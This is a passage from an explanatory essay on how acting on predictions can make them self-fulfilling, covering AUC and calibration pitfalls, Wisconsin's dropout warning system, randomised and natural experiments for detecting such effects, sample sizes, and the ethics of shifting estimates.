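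Suppose a school tutors two groups of 100 students before an exam, and 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B pass. A model learns from these results and ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B. The next year the school is short of tutors and reserves them for the students the model ranks highest. Group B gets no tutoring, and only 30 percent of its students pass.

A common measure of such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who passed above a randomly chosen student who failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Here the ranking is right when the student who passed is from A and the one who failed is from B, and it is a tie when both are from the same group:

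$$\text{with tutoring for all: } \tfrac{80}{140}\cdot\tfrac{40}{60} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{80}{140}\cdot\tfrac{20}{60} + \tfrac{60}{140}\cdot\tfrac{40}{60}\right) \approx 0.62$$

$$\text{with tutoring for A only: } \tfrac{80}{110}\cdot\tfrac{70}{90} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{80}{110}\cdot\tfrac{20}{90} + \tfrac{30}{110}\cdot\tfrac{70}{90}\right) \approx 0.75$$

The school halved group B's pass rate by acting on the model, and the model's score went up.

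van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen in medicine. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the cancer patients with the shortest predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped most. They die sooner, and the model looks as good as ever. In simulations of treatments that help on average, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse.

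A falling AUC can be a sign that an intervention is working. If the school had started with no tutoring and the same pass rates, and had then tutored group B until 75 percent of it passed, the AUC would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.54. The same can happen in hospitals with models that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. As Fybish and Susnjak explain, a high-risk prediction may lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The AUC may then fall, and an administrator who watched only the AUC might scrap a programme that was working.

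### Calibrated and still useless

Another common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 60 percent of the students it gives a 60 percent chance of passing do pass. This check would have revealed a problem at the school, because the model still gave group B a 60 percent chance when only 30 percent passed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more surprising result. If a model is calibrated before anyone acts on it and remains calibrated afterwards, acting on it made no difference to the average outcome in any group that the model distinguishes. Either people got the same treatment as before, or the new treatment worked no better or worse. A company that advertises equally good calibration before and after launch is therefore, without meaning to, advertising that its model changed nothing. (The result concerns averages, so a change that helped half of a group and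 hurt the other half equally would also go unnoticed.)

Retraining hides the evidence because once the school's model has learned from the second year, it gives group B a 30 percent chance and is calibrated again. A tutor that updates its estimate after every answer is in effect constantly retraining. This is how the predictions about Dana could become accurate after her tutor had held her back.

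Economists once doubted that anyone could accurately forecast events that react to the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts of this kind exist. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can also find them efficiently, however people react. But he warns that they can be worthless, and gives an example in which the true chance of an event follows the forecast $p$ almost exactly:

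$$P(\text{event}) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Teachers might give each student as much help as the forecast seems to justify. If the forecast is 50 percent for everyone, about half of the students pass. The forecast is calibrated to within a percentage point, and tiny random variations around 50 percent can make the remaining calibration error as small as anyone likes. But it doesn't distinguish students who will pass from those who will fail, and its average squared error, 0.25, is the worst of any forecast in this example. Forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent for everyone each have an error of only 0.01, because 99 percent of the students pass under the first and 99 percent fail under the second. So even on this stricter measure of accuracy, a forecast that leads nearly everyone to fail scores as well as one that leads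 nearly everyone to pass.

The forecast of 50 percent is also close to performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would fit the resulting data better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is fairly easy to check because it requires only data from the model in use. But to find the best model, a developer would have to know what data every alternative would have produced. Dana's tutor could pass a stability check every month without anyone learning how she would have done with a higher estimate.

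### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A warning system in Wisconsin schools shows how little accurate prediction may achieve. The state launched it in 2012 to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and label the student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. About 97 percent of the low-risk students did, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk students. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

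Counsellors used the labels to decide whom to help first, so a high-risk label was supposed to prevent the outcome it predicted. To find out if it did, the researchers compared students on either side of a cut-off, as Duflo and colleagues did in Kenya. The system added a margin of error of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the student high risk if the result was still below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 was therefore high risk and one with 0.756 was moderate risk. For students within 0.01 of the cut-off, the researchers fitted

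$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \beta\,(u - 0.785) + \gamma\,D\,(u - 0.785)$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a student who graduates on time and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the score plus its margin, and $D$ is 1 for a high-risk label. The terms with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ allow for the fact that students with higher scores graduate more often anyway. The remaining jump at the cut-off, $\tau$, is the effect of the label.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6). A moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The true effects could be zero, or large enough to matter a good deal. If the high-risk label had discouraged students or their teachers, students just inside the high-risk group would have graduated less often. The lower end of the interval, −2 points, suggests that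 any such effect near the cut-off was small, but the estimate is weak evidence about students far below the cut-off.

The scores were also badly calibrated. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80 percent of the time, and so did non-White students with a score of about 0.6. The extra help had an effect of five points, which is too small to explain the 45-point gap between White students' scores and their graduation rate. Poor calibration after launch is therefore weak evidence that a prediction changed anything. Poor calibration could still do harm, because a school that helped students with the lowest scores first would put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk.

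Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help the students the system labeled. They also found that the state could have chosen students for help about as well using only data about schools and districts as it could using individual scores. Just five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and the state could have identified those schools without predicting anything about individual children. Wisconsin's education department (DPI) paused the system in October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs.

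### Shifting the estimate at random

To learn whether an estimate affects a student, researchers have to change the estimate without changing the student. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain that comparing people for whom a model predicted different outcomes isn't enough, because the model is meant to separate people who already differ. They propose assigning predictions at random while collecting data, before anyone trains or launches a model, and then comparing the outcomes.

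A tutor that gave students completely random estimates would waste a lot of their time. A milder version keeps the change within the estimate's own margin of error. Suppose Dana's quiz puts her at −1, give or take 0.5. The program tosses a coin and starts her at −0.5 or −1.5, then does the same for every other newcomer. At the end of the year they all take an exam written by someone else. Chance decided who started lower, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck comes from the shift. Comparing the exam with the tutor's final estimates helps to show what happened:

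| Exam scores of students who started lower | Tutor's final estimates of them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The low estimate made itself true |
| The same | Lower | The tutor still underrates them, but they have learned as much |
| The same | The same | The tutor corrected itself in time |
| Lower | The same | They missed something that the tutor doesn't measure |
| Higher | Either | Easier work suited them better |

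The shift must affect exam results only through what the tutor does. If teachers can see the estimates on a dashboard, the results also include the effect of their expectations. Researchers should also decide how long to keep the shift in place. With ordinary knowledge tracing, a student given a low starting estimate may get only one extra exercise, so a single shift mostly tests whether the effect of a wrong starting estimate lasts. To imitate a grader that keeps marking correct answers wrong, the program would have to lower the estimate repeatedly for weeks.

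If a low start frustrates strong students and reassures weak ones, the effects may cancel out in the average. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that their test, which compares overall outcomes, can show that predictions affect people but can't rule out an effect. Researchers can partly address this by deciding in advance to look separately at students whose earlier grades were much better than their quiz scores.

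### Using accidents

Some comparisons need no deliberate shift. A cut-off like Wisconsin's takes almost no effort to study, because the institution has already treated the people on either side differently. The method works only if nobody can nudge a score across the line and nothing else changes there. It also uses very little of the data. Of 215,000 students, only 1,888 were in districts that used the system and close enough to the line between moderate and high risk to count. Many tutors have no suitable cut-off. Some make exercises gradually harder as their estimate rises, so there is no line to compare across. Others have a mastery threshold, but a student who just misses it usually crosses it an exercise or two later.

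Differences between graders can also work like a random shift, as differences in teachers' optimism did for Hill and Jones. Suppose a platform sends written answers to whichever of two language models is less busy, and one model grades more strictly. Students who happen to get the stricter one more often will have lower estimates for reasons unrelated to their ability. The platform needs to record which model graded each answer, and the researchers need to be sure the models don't differ in other ways that affect learning, such as the quality of their explanations.

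Updates are riskier to use because everyone usually gets the new version at the same time. If students differ before and after an update, the cause may be the start of exam season or a new teacher. A platform can avoid this problem by releasing each update to a random half of its users a few weeks early.

### Changing only the label

Auditors can test a system without any students. They can give it the same work twice with a different description of the writer each time, as researchers did with persuasive essays, or give it the same answer in different wording, as Kamalov and colleagues did with their three graders. This test takes by far the least effort, and an outsider can run it in an afternoon and repeat it whenever the model changes.

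The audit can also be much larger than most so far. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5 percent of answers in second-language English and none in standard English. An auditor would need about 160 pairs of answers to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, four times as many as Kamalov's team wrote.

But such a test can't show whether different feedback changes what students learn, and it covers only the labels the auditor thought to try.

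### Tasks that ignore the estimate

A tutor can also pick a few exercises, for example one in twenty, at random from the year's material, ignoring its estimate of the student. Re-testing students it may underrate can correct its mistakes, but a random exercise also serves as a measurement, because every student has the same chance of getting it.

For Dana, five tasks of middling difficulty could be enough to reveal that the tutor underestimates her. The tutor estimates her chance of success on each at 27 percent, when it is really 73 percent. A student with a 27 percent chance would get at least four right only 2 percent of the time, while Dana would do so 59 percent of the time. Across thousands of students, the same tasks show whether the tutor is too pessimistic about a whole group.

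These tasks have to come early. If Dana has spent a year on easy algebra, her ability may have dropped to the level of the estimate, and her results on random tasks would then match it. Used alone, the tasks can show that an estimate is wrong now, but not whether an estimate that is accurate now used to be wrong. They also depend on a fair grader and on students who make an effort on problems that don't fit the lesson. The main drawback is some frustration for students who get exercises that are far too hard.

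### A group without the system

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best evidence that a prediction model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or schools get the model, then compare outcomes for all of their patients or students, whatever the model predicted. Perdomo and colleagues summarise one such trial, with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a dropout warning system had slightly less chronic absence than schools without one, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

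Comparing people who choose a system with people who don't is a poor substitute for a randomised experiment. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) made four large comparisons on Twitter between estimates from users' own choices and results from randomised experiments on the same population. Even after adjusting for other differences, the estimates were poor, and all but one had the wrong sign, which would lead a platform to mistake harm for benefit or the reverse.

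In a trial of a predictive model, the institution still has to make decisions about the comparison group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that without a model, it would fall back on manual rules and staff judgement, which have their own biases. The paper also describes two trials with very different results. At Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points over six years. In a pilot with employment services, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. A trial that finds no effect may therefore show only that nobody acted on the predictions.

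The averages from such a trial can hide harm to students like Dana. Researchers can look for those students if both groups take the tutor's first quiz and the program runs in shadow mode in the comparison group. They then pick out the students in both groups who did much worse on the quiz than on last year's exam, and check whether those with the tutor fall behind those without it. Some of these students will have had an unusually good exam rather than a bad quiz, but that should be equally common in both groups.

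### How many people it takes

Expectancy effects are usually small, so all the tests that measure learning need many students. Researchers often plan a trial so that it has 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

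where $d$ is the effect in SD.

| Effect | An example from classrooms | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 SD | False reports to teachers who hardly knew their first- and second-graders | about 160 |
| 0.11 SD | The average of 18 experiments with false reports | about 1,300 |
| 0.07 SD | A teacher's rating that is one level higher | about 3,200 |
| 0.01 SD | A teacher who is 1 SD more optimistic in general | about 157,000 |

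Keeping a shift within the margin of error has a drawback. A shift half as large will probably have about half the effect, and detecting half the effect takes four times as many people. If researchers have earlier test scores that correlate at 0.7 with the final exam, adjusting for them cuts the number needed roughly in half. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students raises it, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. With 25 students per class and a typical correlation of 0.1 between classmates' results, a trial needs 3.4 times as many students. For an effect of 0.07 SD, that comes to about 435 classes in each group without the adjustment for earlier scores.

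For outcomes such as passing or failing, Gower-Winter and Krempl derive their own formula for sample size. If a low prediction lowers the pass rate from 65 to 60 percent, the formula gives about 720 people per group. But a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time, because the expected result only just reaches the threshold for significance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the study would need about 1,470 people per group.

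Some real effects are too small to detect reliably, even in a large study. Gower-Winter and Krempl analysed data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had shown recommended clothes in random positions on the page. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section, but tests on random samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 percent of the time.

Harm to a minority is also hard to detect. If a tutor sets one student in twenty back by half an SD and doesn't affect the rest, the average loss is 0.025 SD, and a trial needs about 25,000 students in each group to detect it. If researchers can identify the vulnerable students beforehand, 63 in each group are enough. They would have to screen about 1,300 students per group to find them, but that is far easier than recruiting 25,000.

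A single school can run only the crudest of these trials. A platform with tens of thousands of weekly users, such as Prowise Learn, could run most of them within a school year. The companies best placed to run the trials are therefore the ones whose products need testing. Outside researchers would need the cooperation of these companies, or of a group of school districts willing to pool their students.

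### Preferences have no answer key

No exam can test what the man with the news summaries prefers, but an experiment can test whether a note in a user's profile changes what the user chooses. If a random half of an assistant's new users get a made-up note that they like short news, and the two halves later choose differently, the note caused the difference. The experiment works even for people who had no settled preference before it.

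Deciding when to measure is harder. Researchers should let people choose more than once after removing the note. A difference that disappears after two weeks was probably a habit, while one that lasts six months looks more like a change in taste. Many users will have left by then, and if those who were unhappy with short news left first, the remaining users will seem to like it more than the full group would have, so researchers also need to follow up with the people who quit.

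Choices people make away from the system are better evidence still. One test would be to offer everyone a free subscription to a magazine of long articles and count how many people open it. Another would be to ask what people read in print last week. Choices made in other apps are weaker evidence, because those apps may have learned from the same shortened reading habits.

Most existing measures cover only what people consume. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, proposes measuring a platform's influence by swapping the first two items on a page and counting how many fewer people choose the item that moved down. Researchers can estimate this from an experiment or from a cut-off in the ranking. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, the result is a lower bound on the platform's power to steer people, since the platform could do much more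 than swap two items. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which researchers can estimate such steering without an experiment. But people may click on whatever is at the top without any change in what they want.

Tastes also change without a system's influence. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test designed to separate these changes from those a model causes. The test gives different groups fixed predictions, swaps the predictions after a set period, and repeats this many times. If the data repeatedly change when the predictions do, the model is probably the cause. In simulations, the test gave false positives in 0 to 20 percent of runs. It suits quick reactions such as clicks better than lasting tastes, because someone who has lost patience with long articles may not regain it when the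 prediction changes.

The hardest comparison is with having no system. Researchers can never observe how one person would have developed without the system, only how a similar group developed on average. Such a group is easy to find for a new tutor but hard to find for recommendation feeds, because hardly anyone has grown up without them. People who leave one feed often move to another or hear about its content from friends, and people who avoid feeds altogether are unusual in other ways. Comparing two versions of a system is usually more practical. This can show that one version narrows people's interests more than the other, but not whether both narrow them compared with having no system.

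### Is it fair to shift someone's estimate?

Rosenthal and Jacobson only raised teachers' expectations, because lowering them could have hurt children. A tutor could likewise shift its estimates only upwards. This would show whether students gain from a higher estimate, but not how much a lower one harms them. The harder exercises that come with a higher estimate can also hurt students.

The best argument for shifting estimates both up and down is that, within the margin of error, there is little evidence that the original estimate is better than the shifted one. The tutor already starts many students too low by accident, and nobody checks what happens to them. The argument weakens as evidence comes in. After ten exercises the tutor can estimate Dana's ability more accurately, and deliberately keeping her estimate low would mean ignoring those results. Long experiments therefore need someone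 outside the company to review the results during the trial and stop it if one group is falling behind. They should also include extra teaching afterwards for students who lost ground.

Students and their parents should be able to refuse to take part. Telling them whether an estimate was raised or lowered would spoil the experiment, but a company can explain beforehand that starting levels will vary slightly at random, and give the details afterwards. OkCupid corrected its false match percentages only afterwards, which may be tolerable when the experiment affects a message to a stranger, but is a poor model for one that affects a year of a child's mathematics education.

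Consent matters for ordinary predictions as well. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin student, objecting to the state's high-risk labels: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." For students near the cut-off, the labels don't seem to have had the effect she feared. But nobody could have known that when the state introduced the labels, and the comparison that suggests it came more than ten years later.

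Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that when an effect is subtle and testing for it would be too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use a predictive model unless some other method can detect the effect. This seems too strict for a tutor that sets algebra exercises, since random tasks and outside exams would catch many of its mistakes with little risk. Their argument is more persuasive for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as choosing a school track.

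Experiments on preferences are also harder to undo than experiments on abilities. Dana's school can later teach her any algebra she misses because of a shifted estimate. But if an experiment changes what the man enjoys reading, the researchers can delete the false note but can't restore his old taste, and he may no longer want them to. Such experiments should therefore be short and limited to preferences like the length of a summary, even though the changes people worry about most, such as those in political views, take longer and matter more.
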